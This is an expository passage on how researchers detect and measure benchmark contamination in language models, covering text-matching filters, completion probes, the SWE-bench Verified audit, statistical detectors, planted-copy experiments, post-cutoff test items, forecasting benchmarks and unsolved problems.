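The oldest check searches for runs of words or characters that appear in both a test item and a training text. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on compact models for robots, describes a more careful version. The developers indexed every run of five words in the benchmark questions, gave more weight to rare runs, considered the answers as well as the questions, and inspected borderline cases by hand.

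Outsiders who can't see the training corpus sometimes search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the search results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. These matches show that a developer could easily have collected those questions, but not that any model was trained on them.

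Developers who check their training data for test items can miss even exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for the model's last phase of training. The Olmo team had filtered the data for test items and was reporting scores on ZebraLogic at the time. It has since fixed the error.

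Reworded items are much harder to catch this way. Spiesberger and colleagues paired test items with confirmed duplicates and tested the pairs against published filters, including those for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3. The best filter removed 6.5% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and no filter removed as much as 0.3% of the pairs for MBPP. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. A developer that reports having "decontaminated" its data has usually removed little beyond word-for-word copies.

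### Searching by meaning

To find semantic duplicates, researchers use an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of the data from its first phase, about 260 gigabytes in total, which took eight high-end processors two days. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they collected up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets.

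Two texts about the same subject can score as similar without posing the same problem, so a second step has to confirm the matches. Spiesberger and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge each pair and a stronger model recheck the pairs it flagged. They also labelled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini 3 Flash recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which one problem was only part of the other. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

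By this method, every MBPP item and 76% of the CodeForces items had at least one semantic duplicate in the corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues call both figures lower bounds, because the judge misses duplicates and they did not search most of the first-phase data. This is convincing for MBPP, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's mistakes could explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain. With 100 candidates per item, a judge that wrongly flagged 1.4% of them, independently of one another, would find a "duplicate" for three-quarters of the items even if there were none. The second judge makes that less likely, but a more reliable figure is the 28.4% of CodeForces items whose closest match was a duplicate.

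Few outsiders can run this check, because makers of the leading models don't publish their training data. Developers can run it on their own data, as *IronLLM*'s developers did with their fine-tuning examples. They counted an example as a match only if it had the same meaning as a benchmark question and required working out the same thing.

### Asking the model to finish the question

Anyone who can use a model can check whether it recites test items. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a simple check in which the tester shows the model the first 60% of a problem and lets it continue. If the model supplies the missing words and then the right answer, it has very probably seen the problem before.

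The hint has to leave out something that a well-informed stranger couldn't guess. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in each multiple-choice question, told the model which option was right, and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. GPT-4o supplied it 15.6% of the time, which is hard to explain by knowledge of the subject. They also blanked out a word in the question, and GPT-4o filled it in 62.1% of the time. That is much weaker evidence, because the rest of a sentence often gives a missing word away, and Reddy M and Karmakar compared the result with picking a word at random. (DeepSeek-R1 scored exactly zero on both tasks while nearly matching the hidden option more often than any other model, which looks like a fault in how the program read its answers.)

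A better comparison is with similar material outside the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming repairs, in which models named the file that needed repair up to 76% of the time. For files from outside the benchmark, they did so up to 53% of the time. The gap suggests contamination, but the models would have achieved most of their raw success rate without it.

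A model may have seen the answers even if a hint test fails to show it. The model may have learned from a text that it can't recite, or the tester may have given up too early.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent use of the hint test led OpenAI to abandon a benchmark it had helped create. SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of programming ability. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

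OpenAI first became suspicious because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required a new setting named `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of Django might have added a setting with that name, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

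To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received a problem's identifier, its description, the original human repair and the tests, and had 15 turns to get task-specific details out of the other model. It could change its instructions and questions after each reply, and could write the opening words of the other model's answer. After every turn, a judge model recorded how much new information had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

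All three models reproduced repairs or problem descriptions:

- GPT-5.2 received a problem's identifier and a fragment of its description. It named the right class and method, and gave the exact condition that the human programmer had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for a repair to Astropy, an astronomy package. It recalled the four lines of code at issue and quoted the programmer's comment word for word.
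- Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier. It produced details of the bug report and the repair, including the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers.

These examples prove that each model had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recite. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tried to count them in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, by having human experts reveal each bug report to a model piece by piece and note when it produced details they hadn't revealed. They found signs of leakage in more than 65% of the problems for every model, and recall of the actual repair or its tests in more than 18%. The lower figure is the better guide to contamination, because a programmer who knows Django well could often guess which file a bug is in.

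OpenAI also found faults in the benchmark itself. Its staff picked out the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of the 138 were faulty. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function named `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the report didn't describe, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the reviewers looked only at problems that o3 didn't consistently solve. They found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

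Together, the two findings mean that a test demanding an unmentioned name will fail a model that works out a sound repair but may pass one that remembers the original. If none of the 82 faulty problems could be solved without remembering the original repairs, a model without those memories could score at most about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, so gains near the top of the scale were likely to reflect recall more than skill. OpenAI recommended using another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead.

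Chen, Yang and colleagues also estimated how much familiarity contributes to the scores. They disguised each project without changing what its code did, mainly by renaming its files, functions and variables, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The share of problems solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Rewording the bug report alone had almost no effect. On 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini, that model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make repairs harder. However, this result comes from one model and only 19 solved problems. Some of the drop on the older problems probably reflects ordinary knowledge of famous projects, which a working programmer would also miss if everything were renamed.

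When a check flags some problems, a developer can exclude them without dropping the whole benchmark. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. *SWE Atlas* also compares models' successful solutions on its own benchmark with the reference solutions, and finds little overlap. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model could still remember the idea of a repair and write it in different code.

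### Looking for familiarity in the probabilities

A model that saw a passage in training should give its tokens higher probabilities than it otherwise would. The usual summary is the loss,

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where T is the number of tokens in the passage and p is the probability the model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. A low loss means that the passage held few surprises. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, since unfamiliar text should contain at least a few that the model didn't expect. Both methods need the probabilities themselves, which companies that sell access to closed models seldom reveal in full.

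A passage can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, like a nursery rhyme or a standard legal clause. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on 11 models with known training data. Guessing would rank a dataset from the training corpus above one from outside it 50% of the time. Loss did so 59% of the time and Min-K% 60%.

A newer method, CoDeC, uses each text as its own comparison. It measures the model's probabilities for the text twice, once with the text alone and once with other examples from the same dataset in front. If the dataset is new to the model, the examples help because they reveal its style and vocabulary. If the model already knows the dataset, they help little and may interfere with recall. CoDeC scored 96%. Lau and colleagues built a version that needs no probabilities. It asks the model for a single token with and without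 the examples and records whether the token is right. An audit of 16 positions in each of 100 documents takes 3,200 requests. This version scored 95%, but Lau and colleagues treat their results on commercial models as exploratory and point out where those results are unreliable.

Telling whole datasets apart is easier than auditing a benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two other statistical methods on 25 models and found that they were right in only 201 of 335 cases. CoDeC gave high scores both to the part of a dataset that a model had trained on and to a similar part that it hadn't. The second method compares the benchmark with text known to be new to the model, and it raised false alarms when the two differed in style. The third generates its own comparison text, but a benchmark contains too few examples for it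 to do this well.

Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* by contaminating some on purpose. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on worked answers to half the questions in six benchmarks, which raised its average score 8.8 points above that of a model with clean training. At that stage, loss and Min-K% could tell questions the model had seen from those it hadn't about 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues then applied a short round of reinforcement learning, which strengthens steps that lead to right answers, using only clean questions. The detectors' accuracy fell towards guessing, but the model still scored 5 points higher than one with clean training throughout. They traced the fall in accuracy to a rule in common reinforcement-learning methods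 that limits how much each update can change the model. Contamination remained as detectable as before when they used a simpler method without the rule, but became harder to detect when they added the rule to it.

They also contaminated finished reasoning models in a last training step, again with written-out reasoning. Nearly all of the ten detectors did about as well as guessing. The training had also made the models more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, so confidence no longer separated seen questions from unseen ones. Detection is even harder for an outside auditor, who can test only the question and the final answer because developers don't publish the long chains of reasoning in the training text.

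A report of "no evidence of contamination" may therefore mean only that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of items an auditor needs to have an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of items that the model saw, and e is the average difference between the scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5, the auditor needs 25 items when the model saw all of them, but about 2,500 when it saw a tenth of them. On a 200-question bar exam, the same check would reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen at least 35% of the questions. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula failed at the small sample sizes it gave, so it is only a rough guide. In their experiments, word-for-word exposure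 was easier to detect than exposure to paraphrases.

All these checks also go out of date. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark that is uncontaminated now may be included in a later web crawl.

### Planting copies of a test

Finding a copy of the test in the corpus doesn't show how much it raised the score. Researchers can measure that directly by training models that differ only in whether they saw the test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added the test questions and solutions of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, to training corpora. They varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162 and trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights.

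With ten copies of the test or fewer, the models did about as badly as those that had never seen it. Near 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. The probabilities they assigned to the test's text changed with far fewer copies. A single copy brought the loss on the test below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for unlimited training on clean text. A model can therefore show traces of having seen a test before its answers improve.

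They then altered the problems, changing only the words or only the numbers. Scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models, essentially zero, regardless of the number of copies. The models had memorised the solutions and couldn't apply them to other problems.

The gains also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56, but at 1 they fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Reciting a solution requires getting every token right, so small chances of error add up. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, a model will recite a 100-token solution correctly 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. A model that understands a problem can phrase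 a step differently and still reach the answer. A steep fall at higher temperatures is therefore a warning sign of contamination, though a weak model's scores may also fall.

Training on more fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. The figure of 100 copies is therefore unlikely to carry over to commercial models, which train on far more text but also need fewer repetitions for the same effect. The models in this study were tiny by 2026 standards. For the largest, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, a share that no benchmark could approach in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the thresholds may shift with scale, and that their models were too small to show how contamination interacts with real reasoning ability.

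### Gains that stop at the edge of the benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a similar experiment with larger models and semantic duplicates. They split each benchmark in half, trained the models on duplicates of one half and tested them on both. On MuSR, which asks multi-step reasoning questions about invented stories, Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Training on exact copies raised accuracy about as much as training on rewritten stories. Training on the non-duplicate texts in the corpus that most resembled MuSR had almost no effect on accuracy.

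They then tried a more realistic amount of duplication. Their corpus search had suggested that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, so they mixed duplicates of half of MuSR into ordinary training data at that rate. They trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights, on this mixture. On the half of MuSR that they hadn't duplicated, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data.

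Scores on TrueDetective, another set of mystery puzzles, mostly stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The higher MuSR score was not a sign of better reasoning, even though the model had never seen the test items in any form.

The evidence that the gains don't carry over to other benchmarks is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Olmo 3 got 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. One of the Qwen models did improve on them slightly. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, from 55% to 67%. On ZebraLogic, training on the rewritten puzzles barely helped.

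The "realistic" rate also needs some care, because the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR and the rate came from a different benchmark. The experiment duplicated 125 items at once, so 5% of the training examples were MuSR-style stories, and the models went through them up to ten times. For items in the other half, those stories were practice on the same kind of task rather than duplicates. Part of Olmo 3's 11-point lead arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. But the lead was already clear after five passes in both Qwen models, so the overall finding is fairly solid.

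### Why copies helped more widely in one study than in the other

In the planted-copies experiment the gains vanished when a problem changed at all, while in the Olmo 3 experiment they spread to items the model had never seen. Model size probably explains some of this difference. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how training on a text and training on its translation change a model's weights. In weak models the changes depended mainly on surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a text and its translation changed the weights in increasingly similar directions. A large model may therefore learn the content of a problem where a small one learns only the wording. The small models in the planted-copies experiment also had little mathematical ability to build on, since they solved almost nothing without copies.

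Variety in the training data seems to matter as well. Schaeffer and colleagues planted the same solutions repeatedly, which encourages memorisation. Even Olmo 3 behaved a little like the small models when it trained on exact copies of MBPP items, gaining 16.6 points on those items and only 2.4 on the others. With semantic duplicates, it gained 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. Schaeffer and colleagues' results hint at the same effect. When they later trained their small models on MATH's separate practice problems, most of the models gave higher probabilities to the solutions of altered problems, though not high enough to solve many. *Hubble* (2025), which also planted test items, found that models didn't carry over what they had learned from an item to the same sentence with a small change.

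The two studies also measured different things. Schaeffer and colleagues altered the copied problems, while Spiesberger and colleagues tested other problems from the same benchmark. MuSR items are fairly alike, so a model that learns how one story works has learned a good deal about the rest. This is less true of competition mathematics. No single experiment has yet varied size, variety and benchmark separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

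A model can still recall answers it has seen after a tester rewords the questions. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built programming tasks with four options, where the right option depended on a private list and could not be worked out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the list entries for a different half of the tasks, and compared their answers to the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points in models with 7 billion and 31 billion weights. The gain was nearly the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and it was still 3 to 6 points when Singh changed the structure of the data or the names of the functions. All of the gain came from exposure, since a model could only guess without the list.

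A sharp drop in a model's score when questions are reworded is good evidence that it was recalling answers, although some models do worse on new wording for other reasons. A steady score is much weaker evidence against recall, especially for a large model that may have been trained on the same problem in many forms. When the training data is not public, comparing scores on questions written before and after the training cutoff is usually more informative than further rewording.

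## Choosing questions the model cannot have seen

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its release. This is a firmer guarantee than any search of a training corpus can give, and the examiner doesn't need the developer's help to get it. But someone has to write the question and work out the right answer, the question may closely resemble thousands of old ones, and it doesn't stay new for long. Examiners have five main sources of unseen questions, which differ in how much work they require and how the questions leak into training data.

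| Source of items | Cost | How items still leak | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Low where contests and exam boards write them anyway | Wrong cutoff dates, resemblance to old items, search tools | Comparing models on an established subject |
| A private question set | High, since experts must write and check each item | Through the servers of the company whose model takes the test, or through staff and funders | Testing again and again over years, or testing for one's own work |
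| Items generated by a program | Low for each item once the program exists | The model may have practised on the same template | Skills with exact rules, when the test needs thousands of items |
| Forecasts of future events | Low to write, but the answers take weeks or months to arrive | Search tools, if the test uses events that are already over | Judgement under uncertainty |
| Unsolved problems | Very high, and perhaps no passes at all | Forgotten solutions in old papers | Claims that a system can go beyond what people know |

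### The week GPT-4's training data ran out

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said that most of its training data ended in September 2021. Within days, Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, tried it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tried problems from different weeks of 2021. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), they reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

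These trials were informal and used few problems, but the change was abrupt enough to be persuasive. Contest problems may get harder over the years, but they are unlikely to get much harder from one week to the next.

New contest problems take little effort to obtain because people write them anyway, though some contests supply very few. Using new problems also doesn't stop models from benefiting from practice on similar items, which raised their scores even on MuSR stories they had never seen.

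### A twin for GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from AI, and matched them to the originals on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. When the team showed people four original problems and one new one, they picked out the new one barely more often than they would have by guessing.

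Some families of models, including Mistral and Phi, did consistently worse on the twin, by up to 8 percentage points. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that gave higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. But even the models that lost most could still solve most of the kinds of problem they had solved before. Contamination had inflated their scores, but they had some real skill, whereas GPT-4 seemed to have almost no skill at Codeforces beyond the problems it had seen.

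Zhang and colleagues kept the new problems private so that developers couldn't train on them. That works perfectly only for models the examiner can run on their own computer. To test a closed model, the examiner has to send every question to the company's servers and trust the company not to reuse it. Companies commonly promise business customers that they won't train on their data, but outsiders can't check. The ARC-AGI puzzle tests have one hidden set for models that run on companies' servers and another that never leaves the test makers' own machines.

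Test questions can also leak through the organisation that funds them. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to a large share of its problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Still, the access was relevant to judging OpenAI's high score on the test, which had been reported a month before the acknowledgement.

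Keeping a test secret also stops outsiders from finding its mistakes. SWE-bench's problems were public, so OpenAI's engineers could show that many of them were faulty.

A business often already has a private test set. The bookkeeper can use last month's invoices, which are not on any website and which a person has already processed correctly. They also represent next month's invoices much better than any public benchmark does.

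### Questions from a program

A short program can pick three numbers between 1 and 100, put them into a story about apples and compute the answer. It takes an afternoon to write and can produce a million different items. The examiner can generate a new batch on the morning of the test, so no model can have stored the answers. The examiner can also make the items harder in measured steps, for instance by having apples change hands more times.

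Questions generated by a program lose this protection if the examiner makes one batch and publishes it. A program generated ZebraLogic's puzzles, but about half of them still ended up in Olmo 3's training data.

A million items generated from one template may also test only one routine. Developers often train reasoning models on generated puzzles, and a model that has practised on the same template can apply the routine to items it has never seen. A generated test can therefore measure how reliably a model carries out a known procedure, but it is poor evidence that the model could work out a procedure for itself.

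### Asking about the future

The result of an election that hasn't taken place cannot have leaked to the model. But the examiner has to wait for the result, and by then the model may be out of date. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this wait by asking about events that are already over. It gives the model a pretend date from before the outcome and lets it search a stored collection of 14,141 articles, but a filter hides everything published after that date. The examiner gets the score at once, and other people can repeat the test under the same conditions.

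The filter controls what the model can look up, but the model may still have learned the answer in training. Chi and colleagues therefore leave out any question that opened before the model's training cutoff. Without search, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all 120 questions right, and 52.7% of the 55 that remained after this exclusion. These percentages imply that it got about 54 of the 65 excluded questions right (83%).

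Search makes an even bigger difference. Six models averaged 68.8% when they could search articles from before the pretend date, usually halfway between the question's opening and its outcome. They averaged 74.7% when the date was moved to one day before the outcome and they could also chart causes and effects. With the live web they reached 88.8%, though some of that last rise probably came from finding the outcome, since the events were over. Anyone who tests a model on past events has to switch off its web access or restrict it by date, and then read some of the search logs to make sure the restriction worked.

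Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, shows how far remembered outcomes can distort a comparison between models. He put yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, to ten large models that run on companies' servers ("cloud" models) and five small ones that run on an ordinary computer ("local" models). He scored their answers with the Brier score,

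BS = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to event i, and y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

Douven averaged the forecasts within each group. On all 208 questions in the main set, the local group's penalty was 35.8% larger than the cloud group's (0.345 against 0.254). On 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, which is after every model's cutoff, the gap was only 8.9% (0.340 against 0.312). Among individual models, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from second place on the main set to ninth on these later questions, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

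The large and small models both did worse on the clean questions than someone who always says 50%. A test on which no model does well can't reveal much of a difference, so this result doesn't show that the large models are hardly better than the small ones. Douven also told the models to think briefly, limited each reply to 512 tokens and forbade searching, conditions that don't favour a model that does best when it reasons at length. The study does establish that most of the large models' lead on the full set would not have helped to predict anything.

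The two forecasting studies also give different training cutoffs for GPT-5.4. Douven lists September 2024, while Chi and colleagues list August 2025. Douven's clean questions are later than both dates, so the fall to 8.9% holds under either. His comparison of GPT-5.4's accuracy before and after its cutoff (74% against 53%) may not hold, because if the later date is correct, many of the questions he counted as "after" would fall before the cutoff. An examiner should use the latest cutoff that anyone reports and add a few months for safety.

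### When older questions are no easier

Some comparisons find no advantage for old items. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by writing programs and using tools. Each agent got a research question from a published machine-learning paper, without the paper's methods or results, and had to design experiments, run them and draw a conclusion. A program then compared the agent's claims with the paper's findings and gave an F1 score from 0 to 100, which is high only if most of the claims are right and they cover most of the findings.

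If the agents had been remembering the papers, they should have done better on papers from before the training cutoff than on later ones. Wang and colleagues made this comparison separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. They rated difficulty without looking at the agents' results, based on factors such as how many stages the experiment had and whether it needed a carefully built control group.

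| Model and difficulty | Score on older papers (number of tasks) | Score on newer papers (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Neither model did consistently better on the older papers. Six of the 18 older tasks were easy, against one of the 12 newer tasks. GPT-5 averaged 44 on the older papers and 30 on the newer ones, which would look like contamination if difficulty were ignored. With the same mix of difficulty in both groups, the gap would have been about 7 points instead of 15, and all of it would have come from the medium tasks, where scores varied widely.

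This is an absence of evidence from very small samples, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also argue that remembering a paper would not help much, because the agent still has to write working code and interpret real output. That is only partly reassuring, because the score depends on the conclusion alone. An agent that remembered the finding could state it whatever its experiment had produced. Agents might also have looked the paper up on the web. Wang and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that none had, but they could not block this for the commercial agents.

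A much larger study, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some asked whether a particular result would appear by a certain date. GPT-5.4 got 49.1% of these right for advances after its cutoff and about 50% for those before it, so it did no better than chance even when the result had already been published. On multiple-choice questions about which method would succeed, it got 79% right after the cutoff and 83% before.

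These findings can be reconciled with Douven's. Douven chose questions that at least 75 people had bet on, and newspapers and websites repeat the outcomes of such events many times. The result of a pharmacology experiment in mice may appear in only a handful of places. Models seldom recall text they saw only once or twice, so there may have been little for GPT-5.4 to recall. Scores should drop a lot on new items when the old answers are famous and short, and only a little when the old answers are obscure or when knowing the answer isn't enough to complete the task.

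### Newer, or just harder?

A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that it had memorised the old ones. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation*, had this problem when they tested a reasoning model with 7 billion weights and a cutoff of July 2024 on the AIME mathematics competition. The model solved 58.5% of 200 problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025.

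The model solved 11 of only 30 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is wide, from about 22% to 54%. The drop is probably real, but it could be anything from a few percentage points to 40.

Oladri and colleagues examined where the model lost marks. They stopped it after 10,000 tokens, often before it had finished reasoning. It finished 62% of the older problems and got 90.3% of those right. It finished only 11 of the 30 problems from 2025, but got all 11 right and scored nothing on the rest. They conclude that the model finished the new problems less often, perhaps because they were harder or less familiar, and that memorisation was not the main reason for its success.

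Their results show that the model can solve problems it has never seen, but are weaker evidence against recall as a cause of the drop. Half remembering a solution makes a problem quicker to finish, so recall could have raised the share of older problems that the model finished. The model scored 6.6% even on the older problems it didn't finish, which Oladri and colleagues attribute to remembered answers. The figures fit either explanation, or a mix of both.

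The simplest way to tell the two apart is to compare items that are close in time. The AIME has changed a lot since 1983, so the 30 problems from 2024 would make a better comparison than a sample from four decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could compare neighbouring weeks. Where people took the same test, the examiner can also match old and new items by how many people solved them, or write a new test that closely matches the old one, as Zhang and colleagues did.

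Another approach uses a second model whose training ended before either set of items appeared. Call the model under suspicion A and the older model B:

effect of exposure ≈ (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)

Both sets are new to B, so any drop in B's score suggests the new items are harder. Suppose A's score falls from 80% to 60%, while B's falls from 50% to 42%. Then 8 of A's 20 lost points probably reflect difficulty, and exposure to the old items may explain the other 12. The method assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by about the same number of points. That assumption fails if B is so weak that it gets nearly everything wrong.

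Douven's figures allow a rough version of this comparison, because most of his questions were new to the local models. From the full set to the clean one, the cloud group's penalty rose by 0.058 while the local group's fell by 0.005. If the later questions had simply been harder, the local group's penalty should have risen too, although these models were so poor at forecasting that extra difficulty might not have shown. Douven also repeated the comparison on the 48 clean questions from his original set, in case his extra questions were different. The local group's penalty was then 13.4% larger than the cloud group's, still far below 35.8%.

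It also helps to compare the old questions with one another. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, counted how often each Codeforces problem appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Among problems from before the training cutoff, GPT-4 was more likely to solve those that appeared more often, even after allowing for difficulty. Among later problems this link disappeared, which would not be expected if the newer problems were only harder.

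None of these methods fully removes the possibility that new questions require new facts. A model with no information about a software package released last month will fail a programming question about that package, however well it programs. An examiner who wants to measure skill rather than up-to-date knowledge should supply the facts along with the question.

### Problems nobody has solved

A model can't have read an answer that no one knows. Unsolved problems are therefore the strictest way to rule out recall, provided they really are unsolved.

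In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. Bloom had marked a problem as open when he didn't personally know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found papers that did.

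Finding those papers was useful, and specialists had missed some of them for decades. But the episode tested literature search. The ten "solutions" were no evidence that GPT-5 could find proofs, because a system with no mathematical ability beyond recognising a relevant paper could have produced them all. A problem is listed as "open" when the person who keeps the list hasn't seen an answer. Before using such a problem as a test, an examiner should have specialists search the literature (with the help of a model, since models are good at it), and should record everything the model under test looks up.

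The position in late 2026 is very different. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* mentions that AI agents now solve several long-standing Erdős problems a month. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The 1859 hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject.

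The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which confirmed both the original and a shorter version of 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November.

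Recall is very unlikely to explain a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof would have made its author famous at once, so people are unlikely to have overlooked one in an old journal, as they had overlooked solutions to minor Erdős problems. Fluent writing can't explain it either, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. People still have to check that the statement at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that means reading a few lines rather than millions. In the odds rule for weighing a pass, P(pass | no ability) is therefore about as close to zero as any test can make it.

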